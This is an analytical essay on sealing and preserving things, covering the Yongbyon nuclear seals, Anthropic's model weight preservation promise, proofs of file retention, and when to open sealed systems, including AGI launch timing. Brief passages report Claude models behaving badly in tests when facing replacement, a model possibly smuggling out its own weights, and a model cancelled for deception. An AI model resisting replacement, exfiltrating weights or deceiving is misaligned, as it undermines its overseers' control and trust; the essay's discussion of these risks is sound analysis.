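A promise to keep something closed can be broken while a promise to keep it intact is kept, and vice versa. A government that cuts a seal to restart a reactor has opened it but left it intact, while a company that secretly deletes a stored file has destroyed it without opening it. Outsiders can look for signs of disturbance to check that nobody has opened a store, but to check that the contents are intact, they have to examine them or get the owner to prove that it still has them. These checks can conflict, because inspectors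 may have to break a seal to examine the contents.

### The seals at Yongbyon

North Korea has put its nuclear complex at Yongbyon under international seals twice, and has reopened it both times. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze, and eventually dismantle, a small reactor there, the plant that made the reactor's fuel, the plant that separated plutonium from the spent fuel, and two larger power plants still under construction. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for reactors of another type. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at Yongbyon continuously to verify the freeze, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

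An inspection seal must be hard to remove and replace without leaving a trace, but it doesn't have to be strong. If inspectors find the seal undamaged, and their cameras cover the other ways in, they can conclude that nobody has entered.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, which is another way to make material for weapons. The organisation that supplied North Korea with fuel oil under the 1994 deal then suspended deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced it was lifting the freeze. Ri Je Son, the head of its atomic energy department, asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras, and warned that North Korea would otherwise act on its own. The IAEA replied that this would breach the country's safeguards agreement.

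North Korean staff began cutting the seals at the reactor on 21 or 22 December (the IAEA's accounts differ). They also removed the seals from a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium (IAEA, 2002). By 24 December they had cut most of the seals at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. Two days later, PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that they had moved about 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor. Yousry Abushady, who was responsible for the inspections, later told the IAEA that his inspectors had watched the North Koreans remove the seals and turn off the cameras. The inspectors left the country on 31 December.

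The seals worked as evidence, because other governments learned promptly which plants North Korea had opened. North Korea had also given them more than a week's notice in its letter. But a seal can only reveal an opening, and people have to prevent it. The IAEA's board passed a resolution on 6 January 2003, and the UN Security Council expressed concern in April. In October 2006 North Korea reported a nuclear test. Ritchie's test compares the time a state needs to rearm with the time others need to respond. The freeze was weak by that test from the start, because it left the completed plants standing.

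Still, for eight years the seals gave other countries good reason to believe that the plutonium remained in the pond. With the seals in place, North Korea could not remove the plutonium secretly and had to either keep the freeze or break it openly.

Seals also can't show what happens outside them. The alleged enrichment programme was separate from the sealed plants, so even perfect seals could not have settled whether it existed. Seals can't show what was there before they were applied, either. The IAEA had never been able to verify North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material. In May 1994, before the freeze, North Korea had hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing its history. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that checking the declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss the work.

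Breaking the seals also interrupted the record. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* warned that it might be difficult or impossible to recreate the freeze of late 2002, because nobody outside North Korea could confirm what the country had done since the inspectors left. A new seal can show only whether anyone has entered since inspectors attached it, so it would not reveal that the owner had removed some plutonium the week before.

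The second closure had the same weakness. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down and seal Yongbyon "for the purpose of eventual abandonment", and in July inspectors confirmed the shutdown and attached new seals. North Korea also took steps to disable the plants so that restarting them would take longer, and in June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. That September the IAEA removed its seals from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request. The inspectors left again in April 2009. According to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*, North Korea had reactivated the purportedly decommissioned site by 2021.

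Disabling a plant makes it harder to restart than sealing it does. A cut seal leaves the owner nothing to repair, whereas a reactor without a cooling tower can't run until someone builds another way to cool it. Even so, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that activity at the Yongbyon reactor was increasing rapidly and that North Korea had an estimated few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that North Korea separated four to six kilograms of plutonium there in a single campaign in 2025.

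The same North Korean government that accepted the seals at Yongbyon in 1994 cut them and reopened the site in 2002 when it judged that the other side had broken the deal.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its old models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has promised to keep its old models intact. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, stored as a large file. Anyone with this file and the right software and hardware can run the model. If the company deleted every copy, it would have to train the model again, and the new model would probably differ somewhat from the original.

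In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of any it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make past models available again. It gives four reasons. Some users prefer older models, and researchers can still learn from them. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The reason Anthropic calls most speculative is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

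The promise is cheap to keep because storing a model costs far less than offering it to the public. Storing a file of several terabytes might cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, which is well under 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a leading model. The cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, and Anthropic gives this as the reason for retiring them.

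Anthropic has made one exception so far. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its website, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company isn't committing to do the same for every model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired six other models between February and August 2026, and requests to a retired model normally fail. That document says only that the company "hopes" to make past models publicly available again at some point.

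Anthropic has not said who would inherit the weights if the company closed. Creditors might sell them to a buyer who had not promised to keep them, or an administrator might delete them. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would still count as existing if another firm bought and absorbed it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but thinks Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights until it was safe to release them. He rejects the simpler option of publishing them now, partly because they contain trade secrets.

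Anthropic also hasn't said who may run a stored model or what would justify running one again. For now the company decides, although some partner platforms that offer Claude set their own retirement dates. The promise lacks the review date and reopening test that the Nuclear Energy Agency's standard calls for.

People who want the weights kept can have quite different aims. Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who can't take seriously the idea that a model has morally relevant preferences about its retirement, but is entirely in favour of archiving weights. An archive gives Willison what he wants. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself, on the grounds that many older Claude models appear strongly averse to it. An archive does much less to meet that objection, because it keeps the model intact but leaves it with nobody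 talking to it.

### How a company could prove that it still has a file

Outsiders currently have to take Anthropic's word that it still holds the weights. If a company deleted an old model without announcing it, customers would not notice, because their requests to it were already failing. Cryptography offers a way for outsiders to check without the company handing the file to anyone.

When the company archives the model, it adds spare data so that it can rebuild the whole file even if a small part is lost. It then divides the result into blocks and calculates a fingerprint, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The company registers this fingerprint publicly, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

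At regular intervals, say every month, the company receives a challenge that names some blocks at random. It calculates a short proof from those blocks and publishes it. Anyone can check the proof against the registered fingerprint without seeing the file, and a well-designed proof reveals nothing about the contents. The company must not be able to predict which blocks will be chosen, or it could keep those and delete the rest.

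Testing a small random sample of blocks is likely to reveal a loss that puts the file beyond repair. Suppose the spare data lets the company rebuild the file from any 99 per cent of its blocks, so the file is beyond repair only if the company has lost more than 1 per cent of them. If a challenge tests 300 blocks chosen at random, the chance that it misses a 1 per cent loss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The first month's challenge therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fatal loss, and the next month's gives another chance to detect it.

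The mathematics can't establish that the file is a real model. A company could register a file of zeros and prove every month that it still had that file. An auditor therefore has to examine the file, for example by running it on the company's own machines and comparing its answers with those of the model the public uses. The auditor can do this at the start, or later if the company registers the file's fingerprint on the day it releases the model. If the company's records were poor, an auditor making the comparison later might have to rely on old prompts and replies that users had saved. The IAEA had the same difficulty at Yongbyon, where it could monitor the sealed material but had never established how much plutonium North Korea had made.

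The auditor should repeat the trial run from time to time. A file can survive intact after the software and hardware needed to open it have disappeared, much as a sealed plant can outlast the engineers who know how to start it.

### What proof of retention cannot show

A valid proof shows that the company had access to the file when it answered the challenge, but not what it intends to do with the file later. A company that had published a proof every month for ten years would attract attention if it stopped, and that might discourage it from deleting the model. But if it had already destroyed its only copy, people would learn of the loss too late to prevent it, whereas diplomats could still negotiate a second shutdown at Yongbyon after the reactor restarted.

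A second copy held by an independent custodian would protect against the loss of the first, even if the company failed, but it would also give thieves a second target. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance a year of being lost and the same chance of being stolen, and that these risks are independent. Adding the second copy cuts the yearly chance of losing every copy from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but raises the chance of a theft from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. That added risk is worth taking for a harmless old model, but not for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

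Proof that a model has been retained also doesn't show whether anyone is using it. Someone with access can copy the weights and run the copy elsewhere, and the archived file will still pass every later challenge. A company may also keep developing a model that it withholds from release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions, but will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6.

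Olle Häggström (2025), in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep the weights of every released model, because he finds it plausible enough that keeping them could become reckless. People might discover after a model's release that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can design biological weapons. Outsiders might steal the weights, or the model itself or a related one might smuggle them out. If the danger were severe enough, Anthropic would have to choose between safety and keeping its promise.

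His objection is strong against a promise with no exceptions, but it doesn't count against keeping models that have turned out to be harmless. Anthropic could have reserved the right to delete a model if an independent panel found it too dangerous to store. That would weaken the promise, since a company that wanted to delete a model for some other reason might exaggerate the danger, though the panel would at least make this harder.

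A reader replying to Häggström suggested moving the dangerous model to a high-security site with no network connection, where researchers could study it until a fixed date for permanent deletion. This would preserve the chance to learn from the model while limiting the time thieves had to steal it. But the company would find it much harder to prove that it had deleted the model than to prove that it still had it, because witnesses who watch staff destroy a disk can't rule out a copy on another one.

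## What a successor can infer from a seal, and whether to wait

People can tell from an unbroken seal that nobody has entered a store, but not why the controller closed it and kept its contents. Suppose a city takes over an old army base and finds a locked bunker. The army that built it no longer exists, and its files are missing. The city has to decide what to do with the bunker without knowing why the army locked it.

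### Four explanations for the same seal

The army may have thought the contents were dangerous. It may have wanted to use them later, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did with its Browns Ferry reactors. It may have sealed the bunker for a reason unrelated to the contents, such as a budget cut that closed the whole base. Or it may have meant the bunker to harm whoever took the base next, as a retreating army could do by leaving a timed bomb in a depot.

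More than one of these can be true. The remaining smallpox stocks are dangerous, and two governments are also keeping them for research. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the army had one main reason.

The city can weigh the four explanations using Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior for each one, which is how likely the explanation seemed before the city considered the seal. It multiplies each prior by the chance that an army with that reason would have sealed the bunker rather than destroyed the contents, sold them or walked away. Dividing each result by the sum of all four gives the posterior, which is how likely the explanation is given the seal.

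All the numbers below are invented. If an army feared the contents and could cheaply destroy them, it usually would have, so the chance that it sealed them instead is only 0.2. If it wanted to use the contents later or had left them as a trap, it would nearly always have sealed them. If it was leaving to save money, it might just as easily have sold the contents or left the door open.

| Why the army closed the bunker | Prior | Chance of sealing if destruction was cheap | Posterior | Chance of sealing if destruction was impossible | Posterior |
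|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Later use | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated reason | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Hostility | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

If the contents were easy to destroy, the four products are 0.06, 0.27, 0.175 and 0.045. They add up to 0.55, so the probability of danger is 0.06 divided by 0.55, or about 0.11. The locked steel door therefore makes danger much less likely than the city first thought, even though many people would take it as a sign of danger. If the army had no way to destroy the contents, the door makes danger somewhat more likely.

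Laboratory staff can destroy vials of virus quickly, so a locked freezer full of them suggests that somebody wanted to keep them. Nobody can destroy nuclear waste cheaply, so a seal on it doesn't suggest that anyone wanted it. The city has to ask what the army could have done at the time, which may be very different from what the city could do now.

The successor also has to ask whether the army was able to decide. Governments have wanted to destroy the smallpox stocks since 1990 but have kept postponing the destruction. If the bunker belonged to a committee that often deadlocked, the chance that the committee would seal something dangerous might be 0.6 instead of 0.2, even if destroying it were cheap. The posterior probability of danger would then be 0.27.

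The city needs evidence other than the seal to tell a useful store from a trap, because an army would be equally likely to seal either one. Later use therefore remains six times as likely as hostility, as it was in the priors.

### Chesterton's fence

People who don't know why something exists often fall back on a rule from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he can't see the use of it. Chesterton thought this was grounds to stop him. Somebody presumably had a reason for building the fence, so the reformer should find out what it is for before asking permission to remove it.

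This is good advice for the city. The army knew what it was putting in the bunker and the city doesn't, so the army's decision is evidence even without the files. The rule also requires the city to look for former soldiers, old maps and suppliers' invoices before it does anything it can't undo. It applies to destroying the contents as much as to opening the bunker, because destroying them removes the fence too.

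But the reason may be impossible to recover. If everyone who knew it is dead and the files have burned, a city that followed Chesterton's rule strictly could never open or destroy anything in the bunker, because the rule sets no limit on how long the reformer must search.

The reason may also no longer apply, or may have been a mistake. A farmer might have fenced off a field because of a bull that has since died. The army might have locked the bunker because its doctors wrongly believed that a harmless chemical caused cancer. A reformer who finds out why the fence is there still has to judge whether the reason is a good one.

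The hardest case for the rule is a seal left by an enemy, because Chesterton's fence stands in a society whose members mostly want the same things. If the army left a bomb on a timer, it wanted the city to leave the bunker alone until the timer ran out, and a city that waited until it understood the seal would be doing just that.

### The reversal test

Officials who want to leave the bunker alone can cite Chesterton even if their real reason is that they dislike change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One study they cite asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their own service and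 5.7 per cent chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

Bostrom and Ord's test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity would do harm. That person should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If that also seems harmful, they have to explain why the present amount is better than those nearby. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, because a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few where a small change in either direction makes things worse, and it would be surprising if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for people who oppose raising human intelligence by safe medical means, since few of those people would want to lower it.

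For the bunker, the quantity could be how hard it is to get in. We can ask officials who refuse to make entry easier whether they would pay for a second wall to make it harder. If they reject both, they need a reason to think the concrete the army left makes entry exactly as hard as it should be.

The officials may have a reason to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of a change can outweigh its benefits, and mention the reluctance of the United States to adopt the metric system. Adding a second wall would cost money, and so would removing the first. The officials could also appeal to risk, but they would have to argue that the expected loss from a change is larger than the expected gain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the contents could turn out better or worse than expected.

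A more interesting defence is that the present amount isn't an accident. Bostrom and Ord allow the same defence for some features of the human body. Evolution would have selected against a heart that was too large or too small for the body, so the average ratio is probably close to the best one. They think this argument works only if the feature still does the same job, its costs and benefits haven't changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. Chesterton's rule depends on similar conditions. The city can rely on the army's choice only if the situation is still much the same, the army knew what it was doing, and it wanted roughly what the city wants.

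Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy would raise it just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone starts to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would then want to put the poison back. But people content with the higher intelligence should have welcomed the therapy even if there had never been a poison.

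An earthquake could do the same for the bunker. Suppose it cracks the door, and the city builds a wall that makes the bunker exactly as hard to enter as before. Then workers repair the door, so the bunker is harder to enter than it was originally. If the officials would rather keep the wall than knock it down, they can't also believe that the army's original door was the best possible barrier. They might still have been right not to build the wall earlier, because keeping a wall costs less than building one.

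The test is less useful for the city's biggest decisions. Bostrom and Ord say that it tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, and opening the bunker or destroying what is inside can't be done in small steps. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. If the officials fail the test, the city learns that their reasons for leaving the bunker alone are poor, but not that the bunker is safe to open.

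### Explaining a burial to people 10,000 years away

The city would not have to guess if the army had left a clear explanation. Planners of nuclear waste repositories have tried to write one for people who may share neither their language nor their technology. The US Department of Energy set up the Human Interference Task Force to find out whether there were reasonable ways to stop future people from breaking into a repository by accident. Its report, *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities* (1984), concluded that telling people about the repository could make such break-ins much less likely, perhaps for thousands of years.

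The task force spent most of its two years studying how to do that. It discussed permanent markers and widely distributed records, with several layers of protection against loss, destruction and changes in language. It also developed the idea of a universal symbol for buried biohazardous waste. If thousands of ordinary waste sites used the symbol too, its meaning might outlast any particular language.

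Experts were asked how to mark a particular site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), which stores waste from making nuclear weapons about 650 metres down in salt beds in New Mexico. The federal rules for it covered 10,000 years. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) reports the work of four teams of experts, who described the societies that might live nearby during that time. One team thought that people might reopen the site to store more waste.

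Two more teams then designed the markers. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports that both recommended large banks of earth around the site, inscribed stones, buried messages and rooms with detailed information. The materials should be cheap, so that nobody would take them for reuse. The messages would say first that people made this place, then that it is dangerous, and then what is buried there and why. Some societies might obey a simple warning, but others would want a reason before they stopped digging.

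The teams disagreed about the centre of the site. Team A wanted jagged earthworks that would make people uncomfortable, with nothing at the centre to interest them. Team B wanted to draw visitors to a granite structure at the centre and inform them there.

Each team estimated how likely its markers were to last and, if they lasted, how likely people were to understand them. Multiplying Team B's two estimates gives the chance that someone drilling for water would find the markers still there and understand them.

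| Years after closure | Technology more advanced than in the early 1990s | Similar technology | Less advanced technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81% | 81% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 77% | 68% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 48% | 12% |

These figures are judgements, and experts can differ widely. The six members of Team A gave chances between 1 and 50 per cent that less advanced water drillers would understand surviving markers after 10,000 years. The figures for the early centuries are more encouraging, and those centuries probably matter most, because two of the four earlier teams expected people to stop drilling for oil and gas in the area within 300 to 500 years.

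Neither team estimated how likely people were to obey a warning they had understood. The rules covered only accidental intrusion, and Team A considered its job done once the message was clear, because anyone who kept digging would be doing it deliberately. Team B said it couldn't guarantee that any message would deter people. The study therefore provides little evidence about a successor who understands the warning and wants to go in anyway.

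Two of the four earlier teams had recommended against markers because they might attract curious visitors. Team B disagreed because people were already mining and producing oil nearby, and might drill into an unmarked repository by accident. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the site. If there were a 10 per cent chance that someone with 1990s technology would accidentally drill into the waste at an unmarked site, markers that stopped 48 per cent of such accidents would cut the chance to 5.2 per cent. The markers would then do more harm than good only if they raised the chance of a deliberate intrusion by more than 4.8 percentage points. For a vault under a mountain with no oil, water or minerals, the chance of an accident might be only 0.1 per cent, and even a small increase in the chance of a deliberate intrusion would outweigh the benefit.

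The objection is much stronger for a weapon than for waste. Hardly anybody wants a drum of contaminated gloves, but a hostile government can use a truthful sign to find a store of lethal virus.

A successor also has to decide whether to believe a warning left on a seal. Suppose the bunker has one painted on its door. Say the probability that the army would have painted it is 0.8 if the contents were dangerous, 0.3 if the army was keeping something useful for later and wanted to deter thieves, 0.5 if the bunker was a trap, and 0.1 if the army was only saving money. The warning then raises the probability of danger from 0.36 to 0.64 if the army couldn't have destroyed the contents, but only from 0.11 to 0.28 if it could have destroyed them cheaply. In the second case, later use is still the most likely explanation, because an army that worried about the contents would probably have destroyed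 them.

Readers are more likely to believe a message they can check. The draft for WIPP describes the layout of the site, the layers of rock and the radioactive elements in the waste, and it includes a star chart that astronomers could use to work out the date of burial. Team B insisted that the message be truthful, because people who caught one false claim might disbelieve the rest. For the same reason, it wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste, so that nobody would drill inside the marked area and find nothing.

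The draft also answers questions that Chesterton's reformer would ask. It explains why people buried the waste, and says that after 10,000 years its radioactivity will be no more hazardous than that of the original ore, though the lead and cadmium will still be poisonous. It also says when to intervene at the site. If readers find unusual sickness or high radioactivity in the region, they should look for unsealed boreholes, old shafts and failed seals, and close them using their best technology.

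### Leaving, inspecting, opening or destroying

The city has no such message, so it has to compare its choices under all four explanations. It can leave the bunker alone, inspect it from outside, open it, or destroy its contents. Suppose that opening it is worth 60 if the army was keeping something for later use, 20 if the army left for an unrelated reason, and −100 if the contents are dangerous or hostile. Destroying the contents is worth 0, and we assume the city can do this safely today even if the army couldn't. Leaving the bunker alone for thirty years costs 5 in upkeep. If the system is hostile, it might also do its harm during that time, which adds an average loss of about 45. An inspection also costs 5, and we assume for now that it always reveals the army's reason.

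| What the city does | Danger | Later use | Unrelated reason | Hostility | Average if the army could cheaply destroy | Average if it could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for 30 years, learn nothing, then destroy | −5 | −5 | −5 | −50 | −9 | −8 |
| Inspect from outside, then open or destroy | −5 | 55 | 15 | −5 | 31 | 21 |
| Open now | −100 | 60 | 20 | −100 | 17 | −16 |
| Destroy now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

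Opening the bunker without an inspection is better than destroying its contents if the army could easily have destroyed them, and worse if it couldn't. The bunker looks the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the army's choice implies about its reasons. The first result is sensitive to the size of the possible harm, though. If the harm were more than about 190 instead of 100, destroying the contents would be better for the city than opening the bunker without an inspection, even if the army could easily have destroyed them.

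Leaving the bunker alone is a poor choice here because the city learns nothing by waiting. Leaving it alone is much better if historians are likely to find the army's files, or if destroying the contents is itself dangerous. If burning a store of poison might spread it over the city, a sound bunker could be the safest place for it.

If the army was saving something valuable, a city that chooses destruction gives up a benefit of 60 without knowing it. Against a hostile system, destruction may be the best choice, but only if the city can destroy everything at once. A bomb might go off when someone tries to dismantle it, and saboteurs who saw the demolition crew arrive would have little reason to keep waiting.

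The figures also give a value for Chesterton's advice. If destruction had been easy, a city that knew the army's reason would do about 19 better on average than one that opened the bunker without knowing it. If destruction had been impossible, it would do about 26 better than one that destroyed the contents. A search certain to find the reason would be worth up to those amounts, but one with a one-in-ten chance would be worth only about 2 or 3. Further searching is unlikely to succeed once archivists have checked the likely places, so the city can then be right to act on what it knows.

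### Waiting while something inside can act

Whether waiting is the cautious choice, as people often think, depends on whether anything can change in the meantime. That view is reasonable for a granite block, which will do nothing for thirty years, but it may be wrong for a bunker with a timer, or with people or machines at work inside.

The loss of 45 in the table comes from assuming that a hostile system has a 2 per cent chance of acting in any given year. The chance that it acts at some point in 30 years is

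1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45.

The city doesn't know whether the system in the bunker is hostile. If the army could easily have destroyed the system, the probability that it is hostile is about 0.08, and the overall chance that it is hostile and acts within 30 years is about 3.7 per cent. That risk may be acceptable if it could damage only one street, but not if it could kill everyone in the city.

A system without a hostile purpose can still cause harm while people wait, because drums corrode and freezers fail. Suppose that a merely dangerous store has a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, or about 14 per cent over 30 years. If the army couldn't have destroyed the contents, the posterior probability that the store is merely dangerous is 0.36, so the overall chance of a leak is about 5 per cent. The corresponding figure for a hostile system is 2.7 per cent, so an accidental leak might be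 the greater risk to the city.

Waiting also gives later city governments more chances to open the bunker wrongly, and the world outside will change in the meantime. Even if no government opened it wrongly and the world stayed the same, waiting would be safe only if nothing inside could act, leak or grow.

A long quiet period is some comfort. If nothing has happened after 30 years, the probability of hostility falls from about 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent, because a hostile system would have had many chances to act by then. The chance of an attack in the next 30 years is then about 2.1 per cent. These figures hold only if a hostile system has the same chance of attacking every year. A bomb set to explode in its fortieth year would also be quiet for the first thirty, so 30 quiet years would not make the presence of such a bomb any less likely.

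### When to inspect instead of waiting

An inspection is most useful if waiting wouldn't reveal the answer, the answer could change the decision, and the city can get it without disturbing the contents. The city can start with archives and signs detectable from outside. Power flowing into the bunker or heat from its walls would suggest that something is still running. A cold bunker with no outside power would make some kinds of trap less likely, though not those that use a mechanical timer or a small battery.

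If better instruments may be on the way, the city has to choose between inspecting now and waiting for them. Suppose the possible harm is 1,000, and inspecting a dangerous or hostile system today has a 5 per cent chance of setting it off. In ten years, a new scanner will reduce that chance to 1 per cent, but a hostile system has an 18 per cent chance of acting by itself in the meantime. If we leave out upkeep and the delay to any benefits, the expected losses are as follows.

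| When the city inspects | Expected loss if the army could cheaply destroy | Expected loss if it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 21 |
| In ten years | 17 | 15 |

If the army could easily have destroyed the contents, the contents are less likely to be dangerous and somewhat more likely to be hostile, so the city should inspect now. If the army couldn't, they are much more likely to be something that stays put unless disturbed, so the city should wait for the scanner. These calculations would change if the contents could also leak, or if people doubted the scanner would arrive on time.

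The city must also be sure that an inspection stays outside. At WIPP, engineers who drilled a test hole could cause the accident that the markers are meant to prevent. The draft message explains that a pocket of pressurised salt water lies under the waste. A hole through the site could connect this pocket with the water above or with the surface, and the salt water could carry radioactive waste up. Measuring radioactivity at the surface does not carry this risk.

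Whether an inspection is a partial opening therefore depends on what the barrier is meant to contain. A small hole in a warehouse wall does little harm if the warehouse holds machine parts. If it holds a gas or a virus, the hole may be large enough to let it out, and a sample taken to a laboratory is already outside the store. A camera wouldn't release a virus, but it could reveal secret information, such as instructions for making a weapon. Once an inspector has read those instructions, the city can no longer contain them by locking the bunker.

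The city should treat any such inspection as an opening, with the same approvals and precautions. It can still reduce the risk by inspecting in stages. For example, two inspectors could look only at the labels and report whether the boxes hold documents or machinery. But if the army was hostile, the labels may be false, because the army may have written them.

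## What changes in the world while the system stays closed

Sealing a system stops only that system. If a city keeps a bunker shut for thirty years, there may be an epidemic, a war or a change of government outside. A controller that waits to learn more has to accept whatever happens in the meantime, including anything the system could have prevented.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk that a waiting controller has to compare. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. A controller therefore has some reason to end a state risk as soon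 as possible, but no general reason to hurry or delay a step.

Opening a sealed system is a step, so it carries the risk of the transition itself. A state risk is a danger that adds up for as long as a situation lasts, and keeping the system closed prolongs any state risk that the system would remove if it were running. Dangers it wouldn't remove are not reasons to open it. For example, an epidemic is a reason to open a bunker full of vaccine, but an asteroid is not, because it threatens the city whether or not the bunker is open.

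### Ten years of study against ten years of danger

Suppose a country has sealed the only plant that can make a vaccine against a lethal disease circulating abroad. Engineers know two ways to restart the plant. One is safe and the other would let the virus escape, and today they have a 10 per cent chance of picking the wrong one. Ten years of study would cut that to 6 per cent. Each year until the plant is running, the disease has a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching the country. An epidemic would be equally bad whether it came from abroad or from the plant, and the vaccine would prevent any later one.

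The chance that the disease arrives within ten years is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 0.049.

Waiting therefore removes 4 percentage points of risk and adds 4.9. The exact difference is slightly smaller because, if the disease arrives first, a bad choice by the engineers can't cause the same epidemic again. The table gives the exact figures and two changes that make waiting the better choice.

| Plan | Disease arrives first | Wrong restart afterwards | Total risk |
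|---|---|---|---|
| Restart now | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Study for ten years | 4.9% | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| Study for ten years, with the outside danger at 0.2% a year | 2.0% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Learn the same amount in four years | 2.0% | 5.9% | 7.9% |

The country should wait the full ten years only if the outside danger is below about 0.43 per cent a year. Studying first would also be better if an escape from the plant were more than about 1.14 times as bad as an epidemic from abroad. Few governments could estimate either figure precisely enough to settle the choice by arithmetic.

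The country could also restart the plant after waiting less than ten years. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a forum post about when to switch on a superintelligent AI, derives the rule that the controller should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful opening exceeds the yearly danger outside. If the engineers' 10 per cent falls by the same proportion every year, the best time to restart is after about two years. The total risk would then be 9.9 per cent, which is hardly better than restarting at once.

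The same rule explains why a threatened controller opens the system sooner. Suppose the risk from switching on an AI falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year. If the outside danger to humanity is 0.1 per cent a year, the rule is to wait until the AI risk falls to about 1 per cent. But a government that feared for its own survival might put the danger to itself at 1 per cent a year, and it would switch the AI on when the risk was still about 9 per cent. According to the post, publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to everyone if it made the risk low enough for such a government to accept, but still too high for humanity as a whole.

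The answer also depends on whose losses count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who could wait for a better surgeon but might die first. He counts only people alive today, and assumes they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if a superintelligent AI develops medicine that stops ageing. On those figures, launching the AI now would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

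That threshold comes largely from leaving out future generations. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work, which included them, found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out other important factors that affect which timing would be best overall.

One of Bostrom's results also applies to sealed systems: both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour launching early. If researchers will solve the safety problem in a month, the launch only needs to wait a month. If they will never solve it, there is little reason to wait, unless the risk is so high that the system should never run. The longest waits make sense when progress is fairly slow but still worth having. Bostrom also assumes that researchers learn fastest in the first months after they have the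 finished system to study, and then more and more slowly. If that is right, a controller gets most of the benefit of sealing a system in the first few years, while the outside danger keeps accumulating at the same rate. However, nobody has measured the rates of progress he assumes.

When the controller can also test the system, Bostrom recommends a rule instead of a fixed opening date. The controller should open the system early if the tests go well and keep working on it if they go badly. This helps only if the controller is willing to act on the results.

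### Whether the danger outside will fall

A controller could reasonably wait longer if the world were about to become safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in a "time of perils" because its technology had grown faster than its wisdom, but that it might become much safer if it survived. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines this hope in relation to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord puts that risk at one in six by 2100.

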